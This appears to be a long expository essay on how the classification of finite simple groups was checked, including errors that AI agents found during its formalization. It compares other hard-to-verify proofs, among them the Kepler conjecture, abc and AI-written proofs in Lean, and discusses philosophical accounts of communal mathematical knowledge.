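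One of these false statements was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, which had repaired the largest gap in the classification. As 机器之心 describes it, a lemma stated that two quantities are equal. The agents found that this fails for SL₂(5), a group of 120 matrices, where one quantity is 1 but the lemma requires it to be 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true. But a later argument had relied on the equality, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases. The error still seems local, but it shows that the number of errors is a poor guide to how much work the repairs will take.

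### What the Unbalanced Group Theorem says

Axiom calls the problem with the Unbalanced Group Theorem the most substantial of the 34. The theorem concerns an obstacle to Brauer's strategy of identifying an unknown simple group from the centralizer of an involution. A centralizer can contain a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, which makes it harder to see which known group the centralizer resembles. Group theorists needed to know when such subgroups could cause trouble.

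For any group H, let O(H) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. Cook defines a group G as unbalanced if it has an involution t, with centralizer C(t), such that O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G). This means the centralizer has a normal subgroup with an odd number of elements that is not contained in any such normal subgroup of G.

The group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects is a small example. Its only normal subgroup of odd size contains just the identity, so O(G) has one element. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps objects 1 and 2. The centralizer of t consists of the 12 rearrangements that commute with it. Each of these either swaps 1 and 2 or leaves both in place, and can do anything to objects 3, 4 and 5. The identity and the two rearrangements that move only 3, 4 and 5, in a cycle, form a normal subgroup of the centralizer. This subgroup has three elements,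 so its size is odd and it is too big to fit inside O(G). The group is therefore unbalanced.

The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. If the group under study is not one of them, its centralizers contain no unexpected odd normal subgroups of this kind, and group theorists can go on to identify the simple groups inside the centralizers. They rely on this result in the odd half of the four-compartment box, so a large part of the classification depends on it.

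### The step that failed

The agents started from a proof that John Walter published in 1986. 机器之心 explains that a key step concerned a particular family of simple groups. Walter took for granted that applying a certain operation, which involves the centralizer of an involution, to a group in the family would always produce another simple group in the family. The agents found that the operation can produce a simple group outside the family, which means the family is not closed under the operation.

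Their counterexample was PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements built from two-by-two matrices with entries in a number system of 49 elements. Since 49 is 7², this number system contains a smaller one with 7 elements. Raising every number to the seventh power leaves those 7 unchanged and changes all the others, and doing it twice restores them all. This operation therefore acts as an involution when applied to the matrix entries. The matrices that commute with it are essentially those with entries in the smaller system, and the simple group inside its centralizer is PSL₂(7), which has 168 elements.

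PSL₂(7) is not in Walter's family because, according to 虎嗅网, 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of 2. Groups like this often need separate treatment. In PSL₂(7), for instance, the centralizer of an involution has 8 elements, a power of 2, which makes the group look like a member of the even half of the classification. The exclusion doesn't apply to PSL₂(49), because 49 is not prime. The step should fail in the same way for PSL₂(961), since 961 is 31² and 31 is also a Mersenne prime.

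None of this contradicts the Unbalanced Group Theorem itself. It means that Walter's argument did not prove it.

### How the team repaired the proof

Switching to the second-generation proof at this point would have brought in many new dependencies, according to 虎嗅网. The team instead consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the main idea for a new route came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then formulated and proved a new result called "Preservation of simple tops". Roughly, it gives conditions under which a simple group found in one subgroup is also present in a related subgroup. 机器之心 reports that the result appears as Theorem 2.3 in a 35-page paper on the repair, where the team combines it with existing results to get the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs.

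After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that uses first-generation methods and does not need the new result. This makes the error hard to classify. For forty years the published argument had a gap, because it relied on a step that nobody had proved and that was false as stated. But known methods were enough to repair it and the classification did not change, so it was also a local error, though nobody could have been sure of that in advance. The repair also depended on advice from Lyons and Solomon, two of the few people left who know the original proof well, and an audit ten or twenty years later might not have had their help.

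Better records would have exposed the quasithin gap but not this error, because the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a published proof that anyone could look up. To catch the error, somebody had to doubt the closure claim and test it on examples. PSL₂(49) is small and familiar by the standards of the subject, so a specialist who tried a few cases might well have found the problem. Probably few people tried, since a closure claim looks routine and, as in the quasithin case, using the theorem gave nobody a reason to doubt its proof.

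### Definitions that didn't match

Two months before Axiom's release, *FormaTheoria* described a Lean formalization of four earlier theorems that belong to the classification. The theorems are by Feit and Thompson, Brauer and Suzuki, Glauberman, and Bender and Suzuki. The work took about seven months and came to more than 994,000 lines of code. 机器之心 reports that Axiom built on this code, taking about 1.2 million lines from a later version, so the two projects are not independent checks of those four theorems. But Feit and Thompson's theorem had already passed a separate machine check in another proof assistant, Rocq, after a six-year project.

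The Rocq project had worked mainly from two systematic accounts of a single theorem. *FormaTheoria* drew on many independently written books and papers, and some classic sources defined the same terms differently. These terms included "type I" maximal subgroups, in the proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem, and Suzuki 2-groups, a special kind of group whose size is a power of 2. *FormaTheoria* also found an error in Huppert, a standard reference on finite groups.

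Two sources can define a term differently and both be correct, so a referee who reads either one will find nothing wrong with it. A problem arises when a third author applies a theorem from one source to objects defined in the other. An expert who knows both conventions will usually convert between them without comment. In Lean, the conversion needs a proof, so the project had to prove that the definitions were equivalent, build a translation between them, or revise its own version of one.

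Splitting the checking among people is a bad way to record this type of problem. If each reader silently makes the right adjustment, the theorem is safe only as long as readers know what to adjust. All four theorems held up, but the published statements were not enough to connect them, and the proof relied partly on knowledge that the people who used it had not written down.

### Why the theorem was right anyway

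Over fifty years of split checking, group theorists produced a correct list but accepted a faulty proof of a major component. How easily that success could be repeated depends a lot on why the list was correct. Group theorists may have understood the subject well enough to reach true conclusions by faulty arguments. The important results may have had several possible proofs, so that one could fail without much harm, or group theorists may have been lucky.

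With a single theorem as evidence, it is hard to rule out luck as the reason the proof's errors were harmless. The three most serious failures on record are the quasithin gap, the case involving M22 that the original proof left out, and the Unbalanced Group Theorem. None of them concealed a new simple group, but if each had independently had an even chance of doing so, all three would have been harmless one time in eight. It is unclear how much the 34 deviations add to this evidence, because a misprint has no real chance of concealing a group and nobody knows how many of the 34 could have. If each had a 10 percent chance, all 34 would be harmless only about 3 percent of the time. A missing simple group might also have made other results incomplete, such as the list of all 2-transitive groups (those that can carry any ordered pair of distinct points to any other), which rests on the classification.

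The idea that there were several routes fits the Unbalanced Group Theorem well. Walter's proof failed, but the team found one replacement within its 24 days and a shorter one soon afterwards, and the second-generation proof offered a third. The idea fits the rest of the record less well, because nobody had a spare proof of the quasithin theorem, and Feit and Thompson's theorem still has essentially one proof, which happens to be sound. Even for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, nobody had written out the alternatives in the form the first-generation proof needed, because Walter's argument seemed to have made that unnecessary. Other routes explain why the repair was quick, but not why group theorists were right to believe the theorem in the meantime.

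The mathematicians' sense of the subject seems the best explanation, mainly because they had evidence for the list that didn't depend on the parts of the proof that failed. Axiom points out that the search for new groups ran alongside the effort to prove the list complete. Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the next in 1965. More discoveries followed, up to the Monster, which Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted in 1973. So mathematicians already had good reason to think they knew the answer when they wrote the last parts of the proof, and their conclusion was likely to be true even if the argument had flaws.

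This sense was much less reliable for smaller statements. Walter's closure claim and the equality in Aschbacher and Smith's lemma were both false, with counterexamples among well-known groups. Group theorists had spent decades comparing the main theorems with everything they knew, but only the author, a referee and a handful of readers might look closely at a lemma on page 400. Experts can also doubt a step without investigating it. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time about a subtle calculation in a paper published in 2023, and recently asked an AI model to check the paper. The model found a mistake in the proof of one of the theorems.

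If this explanation is right, the classification is better evidence for the judgement of group theorists than for their method of checking. The checking did well on whether the list was complete, where people had the most independent evidence. Where they had only the printed argument, they missed false statements that a few examples would have exposed.

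## What happened with other proofs that were hard to check whole?

Mathematicians checked other large proofs under different conditions, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the checking from the experts' judgement. One proof had a panel of twelve referees, and another had almost no qualified readers. By late 2026, AI systems were writing proofs that nobody had read through.

### The Kepler conjecture

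In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to about 5,000 possible ways for balls to cluster around a central one, and used a computer to show that none of them gives a denser packing than the grocers' arrangement. The proof had about 300 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

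The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to twelve referees, whereas a paper in the classification might have had only one. The referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, ran a seminar on the proof. They tested many individual statements, some of which took weeks to confirm, and each one turned out to be right. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99 percent certain of the proof but could not vouch for all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in future either. The *Annals* published it anyway in 2005.

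The 99 percent figure was a judgement rather than a computed probability. A long run of successful spot checks is good evidence that Hales was careful and that errors were rare in the parts the referees sampled. It is weaker evidence that the computer calculations were correct, because people reading the text were unlikely to spot a programming mistake.

Hales was not satisfied with 99 percent, and in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the proof. The project finished in August 2014, and its final paper had 22 authors. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes early formalizations like this one as heroic, but adds that most working mathematicians regarded them as somebody else's business.

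Flyspeck was itself a form of split checking. The team formalized the list of possible clusters in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and most of the rest in another, HOL Light, so somebody had to translate the statement connecting them by hand. Checking the hardest inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time, which the team spread over many machines. Hales and his colleagues also reorganised the argument before formalizing it, and in 2010 they published a list of corrections to the original. The theorem was correct and the referees' confidence was justified, but the proof the computer certified was an improved version of the one they had read.

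It took about as long for a later proof to be checked by machine. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine reports that the first version had some problems, which he believed he had fixed, and that the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. The proof was formally verified in November 2026.

### Errors in Voevodsky's papers

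The Kepler referees knew that they had not finished checking, but readers of two papers by Vladimir Voevodsky had no warning that the proofs had not been fully checked. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described both cases in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*.

The first paper dated from 1993 and helped form the basis for Voevodsky's work on motivic cohomology, which applies methods from the study of shapes to algebraic equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own research without noticing anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study, while his colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that he could not rescue the lemma as stated. A weaker and more complicated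 lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published a corrected account in 2006.

Several seminars should check a proof better than one referee, at least if they read independently. Voevodsky thought people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. If he was right, the seminars shared a blind spot that another seminar would probably have had too. Deligne simply followed every step, with the author there to answer for it.

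In the second case the main result was false. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem that algebraic structures called strict ∞-groupoids can describe every shape, if one ignores stretching and bending. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that these structures cannot fully describe even an ordinary sphere. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

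Simpson's counterexample could go unheeded for fifteen years because he had not identified a faulty step in the original proof, and the counterexample itself rested on a difficult argument. To find out which argument was wrong, other mathematicians would have had to read at least one of them very closely. The original authors' reputations made it easy to assume that Simpson had made a mistake. By contrast, any specialist could confirm the counterexample to Walter's closure claim.

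### Arthur's missing references

James Arthur disclosed from the start that the proof in his 2013 book, *The Endoscopic Classification of Representations*, had a gap. Automorphic representations carry information about numbers in the form of symmetries. Arthur classified those of two large families of groups, the orthogonal and symplectic groups, by relating them to a better-understood family. His proof relied on several of his own papers that the bibliography listed as in preparation, and on results that others had not finished proving. Number theorists still used the classification widely, often noting that it was conditional.

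The quasithin theorem had also rested on an unpublished manuscript, but people who relied on it generally did not know that anything was missing. Readers of Arthur's book could look up what was missing, including anyone willing to supply it. Colette Moeglin and Jean-Loup Waldspurger completed one large part of the missing work, the stabilisation of the twisted trace formula, in two volumes published in 2016. In 2024 Hiraku Atobe, Wee Teck Gan, Atsushi Ichino, Tasho Kaletha, Alberto Mínguez and Sug Woo Shin proved much of what Arthur's unwritten papers were supposed to contain. By their account, the classification then depended on only one unproved statement, the twisted weighted fundamental lemma.

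None of this work overturned Arthur's theorems, but it took eleven years, during which more and more research came to depend on them. It probably took so long because mathematicians get less credit for proving something everyone already uses than for proving something new. An accurate list of missing parts made the work easier to divide, but gave mathematicians little reason to do it. There is also a risk that the condition gets lost. An author who uses Arthur's book may mention that it is conditional, but a later author who uses the resulting theorem may not.

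### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In the equation 3 + 125 = 128, the only primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5. Their product, 30, is smaller than 128. According to the abc conjecture, the product is rarely smaller than the sum. More exactly, the conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c, where a and b have no common factor, and the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. If that product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the result in only finitely many cases.

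In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They used a theory he had invented, with its own large vocabulary, and relied on many of his earlier papers, so few people could check them. Workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 did little to change this. Several readers who persisted got stuck at the same point, the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

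Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two experts on nearby parts of number theory, spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi in March 2018. They then argued in a short report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, that the corollary's proof has a gap too serious for small changes to repair. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that one can treat the copies as identical, and that the argument no longer gives a useful inequality if one does so consistently.

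Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had made the mistake his theory is meant to avoid. He said that the copies have to stay distinct, and that the two had refuted a simplified theory of their own. They answered that they could see nothing in the papers that made the distinction matter. Mochizuki's supporters point out that a small group of mathematicians has studied the theory for years and accepts it, and that the proof went through a long refereeing process. His institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in handling them.

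The critics seem to have the stronger case. They named a specific step and explained their objection in a few pages, and Mochizuki's side has not explained that step in a way that satisfies experts outside the group. In 2024 Kirti Joshi claimed to have completed a proof by a related route, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected it.

Dividing the proof among more readers would not have settled the dispute. Someone who checks only the corollary has to trust the earlier results, so they need to know exactly what those results state. The two sides disagreed about that, and even about which objects in the argument counted as the same. The problem was therefore as much in how the parts of the proof connected as in the disputed step itself.

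At the end of 2025 neither side had changed its position, and Mochizuki had begun to argue for formalizing the theory in Lean. A formal proof of the corollary from accepted mathematics would settle the question in his favour. Failed attempts would be harder to interpret, because his supporters could blame the people translating the theory. Attempting a formalization has become much easier since then.

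### AI-written proofs and the Yang–Mills committee

An AI system can write a proof that no person understands, so the proof may start with no readers. By He's count, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems in October 2026. He reports that the results ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal to false claims. According to Quanta Magazine, about a third of the results came with formal proofs, so people and AI reviewers still had much to check in the ordinary way.

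*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers, examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. This is much the same pattern as in the classification, and it appeared within months of the papers being written.

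A separate manuscript fared worse. It was a proof of a 2022 conjecture, drafted by OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and reviewed by another OpenAI system. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. GPT-6 Pro and the reviewers that missed the errors may have shared a blind spot. But OSVerify can also run on OpenAI's models, so how a system checks may matter more than which company trained its model.

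OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory did come with Lean code. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have relied on it for decades without a rigorous proof that it exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. OpenAI took its proof to a committee of five experts: Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and the chair, David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics.

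The committee did not have to go through the proof line by line, because Lean could check the steps. On 3 November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code agreed with the informal account.

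Douglas and colleagues found a problem of this kind. In their statement of 25 November, they reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially a bit too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. No kernel could have caught either problem. Five people dealt with both in about a month, much faster than the Kepler panel, which spent years.

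The committee's decision to keep the proof private while it worked was controversial. Its members came to believe that a short hold before publication is valuable, because readers then receive a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they thought physicists in general should decide on such a policy, so on 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew of. A similar label on the quasithin case would have helped the group theorists of the early 1980s.

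### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. A four-page announcement came with it, but no paper explaining the argument.

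The people who checked the code did not need to divide it up, because anyone with enough computing power could run the whole check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and replayed all of them through Lean's kernel on the day of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independent checker called nanoda then checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the process on his university's servers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all his checks finished without errors and gives the scripts so that others can repeat them.

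The maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code by then. The statement was much easier to check than the one for Yang–Mills theory because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

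The volunteers ran several proof checkers by different programmers, in the hope that a bug in one would not also be in another, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. This was a reasonable precaution, since AI models had helped expose a brief run of such bugs earlier in the year. Breitner wrote one of the checkers, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

Reading the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this a joke, and that the true figure is 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again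 working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. The new proof is less than half a percent of the original's length, and all six checkers Rubinstein ran on it accepted it.

Mathematicians have begun to divide up the proof to understand it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument into 14 components, links them to the code, and marks the few that its makers checked in isolation. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but it only reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so readers still have to take the hardest part from the Lean code.

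This is nearly the reverse of the situation with the classification before 2026, when several people understood the strategy but nobody had checked every step. A lack of interest in the proof is certainly not the obstacle. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

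Another claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, appeared around the time of Alpöge's release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in Masullo's draft within hours. Even a first round of objections to an ordinary manuscript of that length might once have taken months.

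### The cases compared

| Case | Who checked what | What they missed or left open | Who dealt with it, and when | Did the result survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (1998) | Twelve referees tested many statements in the text | The computer calculations, and some errors in the text | Hales and colleagues, by 2014 | Yes, with a reorganised proof |
| Voevodsky's 1993 paper | Several seminars studied it | A mistake in a key lemma | Voevodsky, with Deligne checking, in 1999–2000 | Yes, with a weaker lemma |
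| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem (around 1990) | The authors considered and dismissed a similar objection | The main result was false | Simpson in 1998; Voevodsky accepted it in 2013 | No |
| Arthur's classification (2013) | Specialists used it, knowing it was conditional | Papers that Arthur had yet to write | Other mathematicians, mostly by 2024 | Yes, with one input still unproved in 2024 |
| Mochizuki's abc proof (2012) | A small group of specialists, then Scholze and Stix | Whether Corollary 3.12 follows | Scholze and Stix objected in 2018 | Disputed |
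| Eleven OpenAI preprints | OpenAI reviewed them internally | A nontrivial mistake in each | OSVerify, within months | The main conclusions did |
| Yang–Mills existence (2026) | Lean checked the steps and five experts checked the statement | OpenAI's first formal theorem was too weak | The five experts, in about a month | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers tested the whole proof | No known error; few people understand the argument | Readers have started mapping it | Yes |

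The table includes only mistakes that somebody found. Some unnoticed errors may be much older, so the delays are probably a poor guide to how long errors usually last. Famous theorems also attract more readers than ordinary ones, and Voevodsky's mistakes are well known partly because he chose to write about them. The outcomes may look too good as well, because mathematicians tend to repair the proof of a true theorem they need, while a false theorem in a paper nobody uses can be forgotten. A fairer estimate would come from papers chosen without knowing whether they contained errors. The AI audit of *Annals* papers comes closer to this, although it too could count only the errors that its checkers recognised.

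## Can a community know a proof that none of its members knows?

Philosophers have traditionally treated a proof as something one person can take in. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was really a proof. As Habgood-Coote and Tanswell recount, he thought a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician "surveys the proof in its entirety and thereby comes to know the conclusion". He did not think length alone made a proof unsurveyable, since he counted Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof as surveyable. But the classification of finite simple groups is about fifty times as long, and nobody has read all of it.

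Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, suggested a different requirement, that a proof be transferable. This means that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author. Easwaran wanted to explain why mathematicians reject some arguments that are almost certain to be right. One example is the Miller–Rabin test for whether a number n is prime. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it can be used to show this with a quick calculation. Suppose an author picks 15 numbers below n at random and none of them shows that n is not prime. If n were not prime, the chance of this would be less than one in a billion. Nobody could claim such a small chance of error for the classification. But a reader can't tell whether the author picked the 15 numbers at random or searched for 15 that would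 give the desired result.

The classification also fails this requirement, at least if one expert has to consider all the steps. No expert has had the time or range of knowledge to do so. Some steps would not have convinced a careful expert anyway, because they were false (like Walter's closure claim) or because nobody had written them down.

### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people cannot avoid relying on others for much of what they know. He thought someone with no evidence for a claim could rationally believe it if they had good reason to think another person had evidence, even evidence they could not follow themselves. He also thought they would often do worse by trying to work it out alone. He gave his own belief in relativity as an example, since he had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted he could ever master the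 evidence.

Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five groups to analyse the data. Many authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if their results required it.

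Hardwig reduced such cases to a short chain. A knows one fact and B knows another. C relies on A for the first fact and draws a conclusion from it. D relies on B for the second fact and on C for the conclusion, and combines them to reach the final result, p. E learns p from D. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this that still count p as known, and he left readers to choose between them. Perhaps D and E know p even though they lack most of the evidence. Or perhaps only the community knows it, so that D can say "We know that p" but not "I know that p".

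On either description, as Hardwig pointed out, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the quasithin case it ended with Mason's incomplete typescript. Other group theorists had good reasons to trust Mason, but those reasons concerned Mason rather than quasithin groups, so a hundred more people trusting him would not have made the theorem any better supported.

### Knowledge in fragments

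Habgood-Coote and Tanswell develop the idea that the community is what knows the proof. They distinguish three things that people can mean when they talk about knowing a theorem or its proof:

- Someone can know that a theorem is true, perhaps because a reliable person told them.
- Someone can know a proof, which means understanding how it goes and being able to carry out most of it. Students who have just watched a teacher prove Pythagoras's theorem may know the proof in this sense.
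- Someone can know a theorem by having proved it. Working carefully through another person's proof also counts.

An individual can know that the classification is true by relying on group theorists, much as most people rely on physicists for the existence of the Higgs boson. Knowing the proof is a matter of degree. The philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell say that even they know it in a very undemanding sense, since they can describe the rough shape of Gorenstein's programme. But mathematicians usually expect much more, and by that standard no individual knows the whole proof, though Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community does.

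They model this on sentences like "NASA knows how to make a space shuttle", which can be true even if no employee knows how to make one. A programmer knows how to design the software, a chemist knows how to make the fuel, and together such answers to smaller questions answer the large one. This doesn't require NASA to have a mind of its own. In the same way, the question of how to prove the classification divides into questions about particular kinds of groups. The community knows the proof if, for each of these questions, some member understands the answer and could teach it to others. Some members must also know how the answers fit together, because otherwise the community would have a collection of theorems but no proof of the classification.

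Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that the community had this knowledge in 2004, when Aschbacher and Smith published the quasithin proof. That date now looks too early, because the published fragments did not yet form a complete proof. Harada and Solomon did not publish a proof of the missing case involving M22 until 2008. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell also assume that all the contributors understood their own proofs, but Walter's proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a false step. This fragment was less clearly missing, since other group theorists could perhaps have supplied a different argument.

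The account seems right about what a community needs in order to know a proof, but it is much less helpful for finding out whether a community has it. A person reading a whole proof will usually notice if they get stuck, but in a community where everyone understands their own part, a part can be missing without anyone getting stuck.

### Errors that somebody could repair

Group theorists already knew in 1980 that the proof contained errors. If they nevertheless knew the proof, the errors must not have mattered. The usual explanation is that the proof was what Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call fixable, meaning that experts in the community could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. No single expert could have corrected every error in the classification because it covers too many areas, so fixability depends on the community as a whole.

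A proof can therefore become unfixable as its experts die, even if its text doesn't change. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell value the second-generation proof partly for this reason, since later readers won't need to repair errors that its authors have already corrected. AI may also make up for some of the lost expertise, though Axiom's team still consulted Lyons and Solomon.

It is also unclear which errors are small enough to count as local. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell acknowledge that a sceptic could dismiss "local error" as a way of making mistakes sound unimportant. Their definition requires a repair to be easy and to need no substantial new mathematics, but a repair can meet one requirement without the other. The quasithin repair filled two volumes, so it was not easy even if it used only familiar methods. As with the Unbalanced Group Theorem, calling an error fixable is a prediction until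 someone has made the repair. Group theorists have a good record with such predictions, but that record includes only the errors that somebody found.

Fixability is too generous in another way. Any teacher could fix a pupil's garbled proof of Pythagoras's theorem by replacing most of it, but the teacher wouldn't say the pupil had proved the theorem. The original argument must also have a workable plan. Mason's typescript probably had one, since Aschbacher believed Mason could have turned it into a proof.

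### Would somebody have noticed?

A community can't repair an error that nobody has found. Group theorists therefore also reasoned that if something were seriously wrong, somebody would have noticed and told the others. People often reason this way. For example, most of us are confident that the United States is not at war with China, because we would have heard about it.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out five conditions under which such reasoning can give knowledge. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his names for them: source existence (there is a source that would report on the matter), reliable coverage (the source is reliable), sufficient interval (it has had enough time), silence (it has reported nothing) and receptivity (a report would have reached the person drawing the conclusion). Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use these conditions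 to ask what group theorists could have known around 1980. In the quasithin case, most of the conditions failed badly.

The possible sources were Mason and the few colleagues who had parts of his typescript, and nobody was responsible for reporting whether the case was finished. Mathematicians also tend to settle errors privately, so the source-existence condition held only weakly.

The reliability of the coverage depends on what there was to find. Anyone who discovered a new simple group had good reason to announce it, while someone who noticed a missing case could expect much less credit. But even new groups might have been hard to find. In a 1982 interview that Habgood-Coote and Tanswell quote, Solomon recalled that David Goldschmidt had asked Thompson to imagine dying after the classification was finished and being told by St Peter that he had missed one group and couldn't enter heaven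 until he found it. When asked whether he would ever find it, Thompson said, "Absolutely not."

The interval was too short, since group theorists took about nine years to notice the missing subcases. Walter's error lasted forty years, and a longer interval helps only if people keep looking for errors.

The silence condition held, because nobody had reported a gap. It is also the easiest of the five to check, which may be why the argument was so persuasive. A group theorist in 1980 could easily see that nobody had reported a serious error, but would have had to ask around to learn whether anyone had looked for one.

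Receptivity varied from person to person. A leading group theorist who received preprints and talked to the authors would have heard about a serious gap quickly, while a mathematician in another field had to wait for a colleague or a general journal to mention it. As Pedersen and Kallestrup note, news has to spread beyond its first source. Even specialists could miss a report if they did not see that it affected their own work, as seems to have happened with Mazet's correction for M22.

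Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists in 1980 may have been justified in believing that the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known it. *Knowing from not knowing*, a discussion of Goldberg's framework, points out the general problem that a claim may be false even if nobody has been in a position to find that out. Reasoning from silence works when people would have learned that the claim was false, and in 1980 group theorists would not have learned of a serious error in the proof.

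### Had anyone proved the classification?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that anyone who accepts Tymoczko's and Easwaran's requirements must either drop them, apply them to communities instead of individuals, or deny that anyone had proved the classification. They recommend the second option. A proof is then surveyable if the members of a community can between them check every step and see how the steps fit together. It is transferable if considering the steps would convince the members collectively.

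A sceptic can object that the community knows the proof only if the fragments are sound and complete, and that no member is in a position to say they are. Kevin Buzzard raised a similar worry years before the machine check, writing that "if the research is not reproducible, it is not science." He complained that mathematicians increasingly relied on "unnamed teams of experts" to tell them which papers to trust, and that the classification still seemed to depend on papers citing other papers that had never appeared.

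Easwaran offers the best defence. Readers of a very long proof may have to take some of it on trust, but an expert who doubts any particular step can check it. A reader of a Miller–Rabin result, by contrast, has no way to check that the author chose the numbers at random. Easwaran thought being able to check any step mattered because it lets a community keep looking for mistakes in its own literature, including ones that earlier generations tolerated. Axiom's agents could find a counterexample to Walter's claim because the claim was in print.

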